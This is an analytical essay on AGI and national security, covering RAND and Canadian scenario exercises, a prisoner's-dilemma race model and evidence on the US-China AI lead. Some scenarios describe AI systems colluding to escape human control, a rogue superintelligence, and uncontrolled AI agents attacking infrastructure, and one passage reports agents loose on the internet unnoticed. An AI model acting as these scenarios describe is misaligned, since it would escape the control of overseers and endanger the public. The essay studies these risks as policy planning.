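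Government programmes can also benefit particular companies. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* describes the Genesis Mission as "industrial policy with national security branding". The government gives chosen companies access to federal data and infrastructure, and forms these partnerships before settling who will own and sell the results. If officials believe they are in a war-like emergency, they may be less likely to ask for a better deal.

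But describing AGI as a strategic weapon can hurt AI companies too. The US government has used national security powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and some officials have considered taking control of the leading laboratories. A company that wanted only money and light regulation would take a considerable risk by telling the government it was building a superweapon.

Much of the research on AGI strategy depends on funding from governments or from donors who worry about AI. RAND gets most of its income from US government agencies. Some of its AI papers also disclose gifts from philanthropic supporters, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. The Future of Life Institute paid for the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which similarly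 states that its views are not necessarily the funder's. Aschenbrenner started an AI-focused investment fund after writing *Situational Awareness*.

The critics have interests too, since Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book. These interests don't show that anyone's argument is wrong. Funding probably affects which questions researchers study more than what they conclude. For example, a donor who fears superintelligence is unlikely to pay for a study of how slowly hospitals buy software.

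### Planning without being sure

People who use the strategic framing, such as Mitre and Predd, reply that a government can plan for AGI without believing that it will arrive. Armed forces routinely plan for wars they don't expect to fight, and unnecessary preparations would do far less harm than having no plan. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says only that superintelligence might give its first owner a wonder weapon. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is much more confident, predicting that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that it will become capable enough to make the usual limits on technology irrelevant.

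Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of expected-value calculations to justify preparing for AGI, because nobody has comparable past events or a precise model from which to estimate the probabilities. In such a calculation, preparations that cost $1 billion and have a 5 per cent chance of preventing a $100 billion loss would save $5 billion on average, but the 5 per cent has no reliable basis. They add that some precautions would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, might help contain a superintelligence, but would otherwise reduce competition and concentrate power.

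The reply therefore works better for some policies than for others. A contingency plan does little harm if AGI never comes. But rivals will react to a crash programme or a threat of sabotage under MAIM, even if the government adopted it only as a precaution.

The joint statement in Asterisk shows how much governments could do without settling the argument. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until then, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would not be. The three *AI 2027* researchers gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for it, while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it anytime soon. All five supported the following measures:

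- Developers disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors test models during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers get stronger legal protection.
- Governments hire enough technical experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Nobody gives current AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers treat every model as possibly misaligned and don't rely on its training as the only safeguard.
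- Governments watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. The FRONTIER Act, introduced two months later, would require both, but Congress has not passed it.

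## Scenarios and simulated crises

A government planning for AGI has to choose which contingencies to prepare for, and it can't rank them by likelihood if nobody knows how likely they are. Planners instead use scenarios, detailed stories about possible futures, and ask whether a policy would work in each one. In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials responding to a scenario as it unfolds.

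### What scenarios can do without probabilities

*AI 2027*, probably the best-known scenario about AGI, aimed at "predictive accuracy". Designers of planning scenarios instead pick futures that would matter a great deal if they happened, including some they think unlikely. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), defends this choice by quoting the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1962, introducing a book about Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

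Officials still have to judge how likely a scenario is, but a rough estimate may be enough. A preparation that costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent, so two officials who put the chance at 5 and 50 per cent can agree to buy it. Somebody who thinks the chance might be one in ten thousand would refuse, and a scenario provides no new evidence that it is higher.

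Scenarios also help planners notice when a plan is failing. RAND has long used a method called assumption-based planning, in which planners list a plan's assumptions and then choose signposts, events that would show an assumption to be wrong. For example, a plan to stay ahead of China by restricting chips assumes that leading models will keep needing large numbers of them. A Chinese model that matched the best American ones with far fewer chips would be a signpost.

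### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign policy thinkers, including former policymakers. They assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. Their eight scenarios differ in how many actors lead AGI development and who gains power as a result.

| | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
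|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers** | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: the US and its allies adopt AGI faster than their rivals | *Cold War 2*: China draws level, and the US loses its military and economic edge | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and criminals and radicals have it too | *The Corked Bottle*: an AI disaster leads to a treaty |
| **One leader** | *The New '90s*: US companies and the government build AGI over a year before anyone else | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits China's system of government better | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems work together to escape human control | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China risks war so as not to fall behind for good |

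In the first of the two futures in which the United States gains, AI helps defenders as much as attackers, so democracies can let companies spread it widely. In the second, *The New '90s*, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, and the US government takes direct control of development. The choice between private development and something close to a national programme may therefore depend partly on whether the technology favours attackers or defenders, which governments cannot choose.

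*The Corked Bottle* doesn't really belong in its column. The United States and China sign a treaty that lets inspectors monitor their data centres, but both secretly keep funding AGI, at a slower pace. In the version the interviewees saw, fear of the risks stopped development altogether. War threatens in the column's other scenario, so the final set contains no future in which an agreement works and is of little help to a government considering a treaty like MIRI's.

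The interviewees agreed that the United States led in 2025, with China second, but they disagreed about whether a joint international project could succeed. Nearly all doubted that society could cope even with AGI that did what its developers intended.

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their interviewees were AI experts, who may have paid too much attention to technical questions. Their scenarios also take a thoroughly American perspective, judging every outcome by how it affects the power of the United States and its adversaries. They have no separate category for a future in which both gain at the expense of everyone else, which would probably interest people in most other countries more than the other outcomes.

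### A Canadian exercise

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, an Ontario think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry took part.

The organisers combined five rates of AI progress up to 2030, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers (many, two or one). That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 possible futures, from which they chose five:

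- AI Stall: AI hardly improves, but it becomes more reliable and spreads through the economy.
- Precarious Precipice: AI does much of the work that people do at a computer but falls short of AGI, and one breakthrough could change that.
- Hypercompetition: two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- Hyperpower: only one of them does.
- Rogue ASI: nobody can control the superintelligence.

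*AI National Security Scenarios* explains that the organisers left out futures in which AI stays at the level of AGI, because they expected superintelligence to follow almost at once. If that assumption is wrong and the step takes ten years, governments would spend that decade in a world the workshop never discussed. The organisers did include superintelligence that people can control because some companies and policymakers are counting on it, although they thought it very unlikely by 2030.

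Participants who imagined that only the United States had superintelligence thought the main danger was nuclear war, perhaps because a rival would attack before the gap grew too wide. When they imagined China in the same position, some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody named a benefit. They trusted the United States more because it was Canada's ally. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some replied that Canada should hope to be on the Americans' good side. These answers are better evidence of how dependent Canadian officials and experts feel than of what either superpower would do.

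One participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those where the fewest actors controlled superintelligence. This is a reason not to give any single project a monopoly, unless its members divide control of the project as Forethought proposes. In the rogue scenario, participants considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but realized that this would cause mass starvation. They concluded that governments should focus on prevention and also keep paper records and other backups that work without computers.

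The organisers sorted possible policies into two groups. "No regrets" measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and strengthening cyber defences, would help in most of the futures. "Necessary bets" would prevent the worst outcome in one of them, and include an international agreement that could stop the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world. The organisers recommend starting on both groups immediately because the stakes are so high, although the usual advice would be to adopt the first and only prepare the second.

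Some of the policies conflict, however. TheAI Stall policy is to remove rules that slow adoption, while the Precarious Precipice policy is to set international limits on how much of society countries automate. A government can draft both, but it can't carry out both at full strength. It would have to decide which future looked more likely, even though scenarios were supposed to make that judgement less important.

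A contributor to Policy Forum Politique (2026), a Canadian publication on national security, argued that Canada has strong reason to plan for AGI precisely because others will build it, rejecting the objection that Canada needn't plan for something it won't build itself. But Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 does not address security, according to *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, from the same publication.

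### How the "Day After AGI" exercises work

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are based on the premise that American policy on AGI will develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for officials to deal with most of them in advance. An earlier RAND report, *Strategic Information Warfare*, describes similar exercises in which senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an invented crisis to learn what a strategy for information warfare should cover.

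Each AGI exercise takes two hours and has ten to 16 participants, who don't need to prepare. In the standard version they play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The session has two turns:

1. An expert briefs the group on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. Participants ask questions, discuss their aims, consider options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response.
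2. The crisis takes a new direction, usually for the worse. The group hears a second briefing and decides again, then looks back at its first response. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

A notetaker records the judgements the group's choices depended on, the capabilities it wanted and the plans, or "playbooks", it wished already existed. Analysts then compare the notes from groups that faced the same crisis.

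In 2025 RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 simulation sessions, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 hours of play. The scenarios covered economic disruption, conflict between states and sudden cyber dangers, including one called Cyber Surprise. Girven says the aim is to prepare for crises rather than predict them. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations, with participants including policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners.

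### Two Moonshots

RAND's first reported scenario best shows how beliefs about AGI affect choices. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions. In the scenario's first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

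Participants first had to decide whether AGI was achievable in a year, as China's deadline implied, and whether the American company already had it, as it claimed. The company wanted something from the government, which was a reason to check its claim carefully, but a thorough check could use up much of the time available to act.

They also discussed what was holding American companies back. Many recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a chance to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified government data. These measures would help only if the main constraint was money, electricity or data, rather than a shortage of good ideas.

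Beyond that, recommendations depended on what each participant believed about AGI:

| What participants believed | What they favoured | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| AGI gives a first-mover advantage | A more aggressive response, carried out quickly | A less stable relationship with China, and shortcuts through normal government procedure |
| Falling behind China is a greater threat than AI itself | Speeding up American progress or hindering China's | Less attention to safety |
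| The safety risks are greater | An understanding with China | Some of America's lead |

Two imaginary principals show how the same briefing can lead to opposite advice. The first thinks that whoever reaches AGI will soon be too strong to challenge. She treats China's deadline as the date of a possible defeat, so in the first turn she recommends emergency funding and perhaps measures to disrupt the Chinese programme. When the American company says it has AGI, she wants to protect its model weights and use its lead before China can react. She thinks there isn't time for several agencies to spend months on reviews.

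The second principal thinks that AGI will need years of adoption before it changes the balance of power, and that a rushed system might escape control. He sees the deadline as the start of a long process, so he thinks there is time to test the company's claim and talk to Beijing. He would accept a smaller lead in return for an agreement on safety. Both principals understand the briefing, but they disagree about whether the first-mover advantage is real. More intelligence about China's budget wouldn't settle that question, which depends on other evidence.

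People can hold a mix of these beliefs. An official might believe both that AGI gives a decisive lead and that nobody knows how to control it, and so have strong reasons both to hurry and to seek a deal with China. Predd and colleagues found that participants' sense of how much time they had depended on how they defined AGI.

Participants mostly agreed that the government still needed to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to be able to judge quickly whether a new system gave its owner a lasting lead. They also wanted an established way for officials and AI companies to work together, so that they would not have to create one during the crisis.

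The scenario's $200 billion programme budget is now dated, since it would equal only about a fifth of companies' yearly capital spending on AI. Participants today might be less impressed by the budget and more concerned about whether China could get enough chips.

### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions, held over two months from spring 2025, in which participants faced an enemy they couldn't identify. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack turns self-driving vehicles, drones and robots against people and disrupts water and power supplies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents that nobody controls are responsible. The agents are still spreading and have begun to take over factories. They don't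 communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

In the first turn, the right response depended on who the attacker was. If it was China, participants saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they thought the attack might call for a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. A president who wrongly blamed China and sent forces towards Taiwan could therefore need Beijing's help a week later.

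Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They favoured strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive action.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some participants saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for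 its recovery.

Smith and colleagues list what participants wished the government already had:

- a way to trace an AI agent to its origin and tell an accident from an attack
- the ability to shut down particular machines or infrastructure without shutting down everything, with help from the companies that make and run them
- backups for essential systems such as finance, food and health care
- communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise
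- a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis

Real events have since made part of this scenario easier to believe. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its own agents on the internet, although it had built them and could inspect its computers. In the exercise, the government takes only a week to identify agents that nobody admits to owning. So officials in a real crisis might have to make their most dangerous decisions with even less information than the participants had.

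### Viral Uplift

RAND has also simulated a biological crisis with more participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises involving 119 people. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

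Participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought AI merely worsened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally. They debated whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people most likely to misuse them. Restricting models could hold back science and business, while pursuing known groups would do little to stop unknown ones. Participants also had to consider what should justify retaliation, which is particularly difficult to decide when the first release was an accident.

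Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning of outbreaks. They also wanted to monitor the spread of AI-enabled weapons and improve intelligence gathering. Early warning is easy to defend because it would be just as useful against a natural virus, so a government could fund it without first settling how dangerous AI is.

### Small groups and invented facts

The participants in these exercises are less representative of a real Principals Committee than the format suggests. Smith and colleagues give the make-up of each Robot Insurgency group:

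| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current or former government principals** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| **Current or former government staff** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| **Senior analysts** | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| **Junior analysts** | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Only 17 of the 50 participants had government experience in these categories, and three quarters of the third group were junior analysts. RAND mainly invited officials whose agencies dealt with AI or national security, who had shown an interest in AI, or who had been recommended. People chosen this way may take an AI crisis more seriously than the officials who would have to manage one.

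Four groups are also too few to show how common a reaction is. Suppose only half of all possible groups would ask for a private channel to Beijing. Even if RAND had picked its groups at random, all four would ask for one about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). The exercises are better for finding problems than for measuring how common an opinion is. If one participant points out that the telephones may be compromised, that is worth checking even if nobody else thought of it.

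Prepared options can also steer a discussion. Tired participants with two hours to decide may choose from the list they are given instead of thinking of something better. RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its options between sessions, which probably improved the discussion but made the groups harder to compare.

The design of a crisis also influences what participants find missing. In Robot Insurgency, the organisers withheld the attacker's identity, and participants asked for better ways to identify attackers. In Viral Uplift, the organisers simulated a pandemic, and participants asked for better detection of diseases. These requests are sensible, but a government can't tell from them which to fund first. Participants also don't have to pay for what they ask for, whereas a real official who wants backup power stations has to take the money from something else.

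Everyone on the Principals Committee is on the same side, so the organisers decide in advance what China or the rogue AI will do. That makes the format a poor test of deterrence, which depends on how an opponent reacts. Intelligence Rising, a separate series of games, has teams play rival governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 of these games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with their countries'. But the people who write a game's rules also decide how dangerous it is to race, so the finding about catastrophe partly reflects what they already believed.

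No government has yet faced a crisis like these, so nobody can compare participants' choices with real decisions. Participants who recommend an attack in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences. Smith and colleagues propose giving future groups some of the capabilities that earlier ones lacked, such as a fast way to trace the simulated attack. If those groups handled the crisis better, RAND would have some evidence that the capability was worth buying, but only for a crisis that unfolded as the designers imagined.

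## Whether the first to build AGI gains a lasting advantage

In the Two Moonshots exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The same expectation lies behind the case for a national race and much of the fear that leads states to consider sabotage. It combines three claims:

1. A lead in AI grows, because the leader's AI does the research that produces better AI.
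2. The leader can turn its lead into military or economic power before rivals catch up.
3. That power lasts.

The second claim depends partly on the first, since a leader whose lead didn't grow might have only a few months to use it.

### A model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out for RAND when a first-mover advantage makes racing rational. Two countries each choose between developing AGI cautiously and racing, which means moving faster and putting less effort into reducing risks. They choose once, and neither knows what the other will do. One of them is certain to build AGI first. Four numbers determine the best choice:

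- *A* is what a country gains by building AGI first.
- *B* is what it gains by coming second and adopting the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a cautious country comes first even though its rival races. It is below one half.
- *c* is the harm each country can expect if either of them races, for example from an accident or a war.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. A country can then expect these payoffs:

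| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country is cautious** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Country races** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Racing against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but brings the harm *c*. It is worthwhile when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If the rival is already racing, both countries face *c* anyway, so racing improves a country's odds at no extra cost.

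Suppose that *A* is 100, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 10. The payoffs for two values of *B* are:

| | *B* = 20 | *B* = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both are cautious** | 60 | 90 |
| **Country races alone** | 74 | 86 |
| **Country is cautious, rival races** | 26 | 74 |
| **Both race** | 50 | 80 |

When *B* is 20, a country does better by racing whether its rival is cautious (74 rather than 60) or races (50 rather than 26). Both therefore race and get 50, when mutual caution would have given them 60 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When *B* is 80, a country that races alone gets 86 instead of 90, so neither has a reason to abandon mutual caution. The two cases differ only in how well the loser does, and mutual caution starts to hold when *B* passes about 67. With *B* still at 20, it would also hold if *c* rose above 24 or *x* above 0.375.

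Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, so even in the second case each country needs some confidence in the other. If *q* is the chance that the rival will be cautious, caution is the better choice when

*q* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*

In the second case that is 6/10, or 60 per cent. Verification could provide this confidence, but one government's beliefs could undo it. If American leaders think *B* is 20 while Chinese leaders think it's 80, the Americans will race, and the Chinese will expect this and race too.

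Abraham and colleagues assume that the harm is the same whether one country races or both do. They suggest relaxing this assumption in later work, which can change the advice. If two racing countries each suffered a harm of 40 instead of 10, a country with *B* at 20 and a racing rival would get 20 by racing and 26 by staying cautious, so it should slow down even if its rival doesn't.

In another version, the countries choose repeatedly and earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, *C* the return to each country when both are cautious, and *F* the return to a country that races alone. If each country sticks to one choice, mutual caution holds when

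((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

With the numbers from the first case, the expression in square brackets is 14. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, caution has to earn at least 1.6 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 14 more. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes caution harder to sustain. At present, racing probably earns more than caution because customers pay for the best models. If so, caution fails in both examples.

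Abraham and colleagues don't estimate *A* or *B*. Governments have to judge the difference from the evidence for the three claims.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from about 3 to 6 per cent when given as a percentage, and reach eight months when given as time. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of around 3 per cent.

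Percentages like these depend heavily on the choice of tests, because good models get similar scores when the questions are easy for all of them. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the Chinese model scored 97 per cent and the American one 100. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent.

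CAISI combined its results using a method from exam statistics, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests that DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of the tests private.

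Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government testers found that it performed well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, a result that matters more to anyone worried about a decisive cyberattack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

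China has caught up quickly, going from up to five years behind to only a few months, according to DW (2026). OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. But China has found it harder to overtake the United States, whose companies have made every frontier model in Epoch AI's index since 2023.

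Copying may help explain both facts. In a technique called distillation, a company trains its own model on a better model's answers. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. Distillation helps a follower stay close, but the follower learns little from it that the leader doesn't already know. It also requires access to the leader's model. American companies haven't released some of their best models, so they may be further ahead than comparisons of released models suggest.

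Theft could close even that gap. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that AI companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He cites a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and US charges that a Chinese citizen stole Google's AI secrets. But a country that stole a model's weights would still need the chips to run it, and Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on countries just behind the United States.

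### Whether the lead will grow

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. This is the clearest measure so far of recursive self-improvement, though it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. On the same assumption, automating 90 per cent would make it at most ten times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up the work that people lead.

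Faster American research can put China further behind in AI progress even if its lag in months stays the same. Suppose American progress doubles in speed and a Chinese company still makes each advance seven months later. The company would then lack 14 months' worth of progress at the old rate. A government that tracks only the lag in months could miss this change, which might matter a great deal to its armed forces.

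Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, represents the first claim by the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks on its own. At −0.15 a year, half the gap disappears in under five years. A positive rate means that the gap feeds itself. For a country that alone has automated AI research, Sytsma estimates the rate as

1.4 × (*m* − 1) × *s* × *θ*

Here 1.4 is the recent yearly growth rate of AI software, on a logarithmic scale, and *m* is how many times faster automation makes that progress. *s* is the share of software progress that matters for the overall quality of AI, and *θ* is the share of the speed-up that rivals fail to copy. Sytsma sets *m* at 4, *s* at one half and *θ* at one quarter, which gives about 0.5. If rivals copied 95 per cent of the speed-up, the rate would be only about 0.1.

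So the first claim depends on secrecy as much as on automation. Nobody has measured *θ*, but the record of released models suggests it has been low. It could rise if companies kept their best models for their own research, where competitors couldn't distil them.

### How much chip controls lengthen a lead

Chips become more important as AI takes over research, because a company with more of them can run more artificial researchers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies have been able to rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

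Tighter controls would lengthen the American lead if they slowed Chinese releases. Suppose a Chinese company's new models are each four months behind the frontier when released. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. If a chip shortage limited it to one release a year, the lag would grow to 16 months and average ten. On these assumptions, the controls would add three months to the average lag and six to the maximum.

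The effect on China as a whole could be smaller, since other companies release models in between. It could also be larger if a chip shortage made each new model worse as well as later.

Controls also encourage Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. Brundage notes that China may eventually produce a larger share of the world's computing power, which would weaken the controls further. The controls look like a way to gain months, perhaps repeatedly, and how much that helps depends on how quickly the leader can use the time.

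### Turning a lead into military power

New military technology usually takes years to have its full effect. Britain first used tanks in 1916, but Germany, which built only about 20 during the First World War, used them far more effectively in 1940. In the Perry World House and RAND volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would face similar delays. Even if AGI invented an excellent way to coordinate swarms of drones, somebody would still have to build the factories and train the soldiers, and officials would have to settle thousands of small disputes. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, assumes that integrating AGI widely into large economies and armed forces would take more than a few years.

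If they are right, a lead of seven or even 16 months is too short to build most weapons in large numbers. The leader might produce a better design, but rivals with slightly older AI would have time to respond.

Cyberweapons are the main exception, because an attacker can use a new program as soon as it works. Fearon accepts that an AI able to disable an enemy's military communications and block all the enemy's cyberattacks could greatly help a conventional attack in the short run. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. A few months' lead could be enough for such an attack, so the second claim is much stronger for cyberwar than for war in general.

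A country that launched a cyberattack would still risk nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable, because the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, using an untested plan. If a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). The defender can also add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or hide weapons in new places. A successful attack on the command system could make all the weapons fail together, so Fearon recommends isolating that system much more thoroughly.

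### Whether an advantage would last

Fearon's best evidence against lasting dominance is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous even for the United States. A country that became far richer through AGI would face the same difficulty with China or Russia. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin.

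An economic lead could last longer. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of two competing economies, in which one began with an advantage lasting three months to two years. In about a fifth of them, the follower tended to catch up. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To open a gap that large, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

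These shares aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate at which the technology gap changes on its own from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. Five eighths of that range is positive, so most of the simulations assumed the first claim. These made up about 96 per cent of the simulations that reached the hundredfold gap. In nearly all the rest, the leader spent its extra income on more hardware, which let it use more AI and earn still more. An economic advantage could therefore last without recursive self-improvement, but it rarely grew that large in the simulations.

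The length of the head start made less difference. When investment adjusted quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 per cent, but the follower still tended to catch up in about a fifth of cases. This suggests that measures such as chip controls, which mainly lengthen the head start, would do more to enlarge the leader's advantage than to make it permanent.

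Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Moderate restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the cases without a self-reinforcing technology lead, but in only 6 per cent of those with one. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely, works reliably and never escapes control, all of which favour the leader. Sytsma stresses that economic dominance wouldn't necessarily give a country power to coerce others.

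### Whether the danger comes before AGI or after it

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Brundage, believes the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a faster race could be safer if governments could follow one another's progress, and that AGI could then help prevent wars by simulating how a rival would respond to a threat or a blockade.

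Brundage sees the speed of the race as the danger. He notes that companies once held back some models for many months before release, but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He worries that automated weapons could start a war before people understood what was happening, and that a state might attack because it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect different timetables. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long time for misunderstandings. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, racing would shorten the uncertain period very little and leave less time for safety work. Kreps's argument also requires more openness than governments are likely to allow in a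 race. Governments that believe the winner gains a lasting advantage have a strong reason to hide their progress.

Fearon worries more about what happens after AGI arrives, but he expects the worst harm to come from terrorists and other small groups that use it to make biological or chemical weapons. A lead over China would do little to stop them. Even a false belief in a decisive advantage can lead to war, so strategists who exaggerate the first-mover advantage could make the years before AGI more dangerous.

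### What would settle the three claims

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **A lead grows** | As AI takes over more research at American companies, Chinese models fall further behind on private tests, and in months as well as scores | American companies automate most of their research, and Chinese models stay about seven months behind or catch up |
| **The leader can use it in time** | Armed forces turn new models into working capabilities within months, and defenders with slightly older AI can't stop them in realistic exercises | Defenders fix the flaws that new models find before attackers can use them, and new weapons still take years to deploy |
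| **The power lasts** | The leader's income and computing power keep pulling away after rivals have adopted similar AI, or it can track their nuclear forces despite countermeasures | Rivals' growth recovers once they adopt the technology, and their nuclear forces stay hidden |

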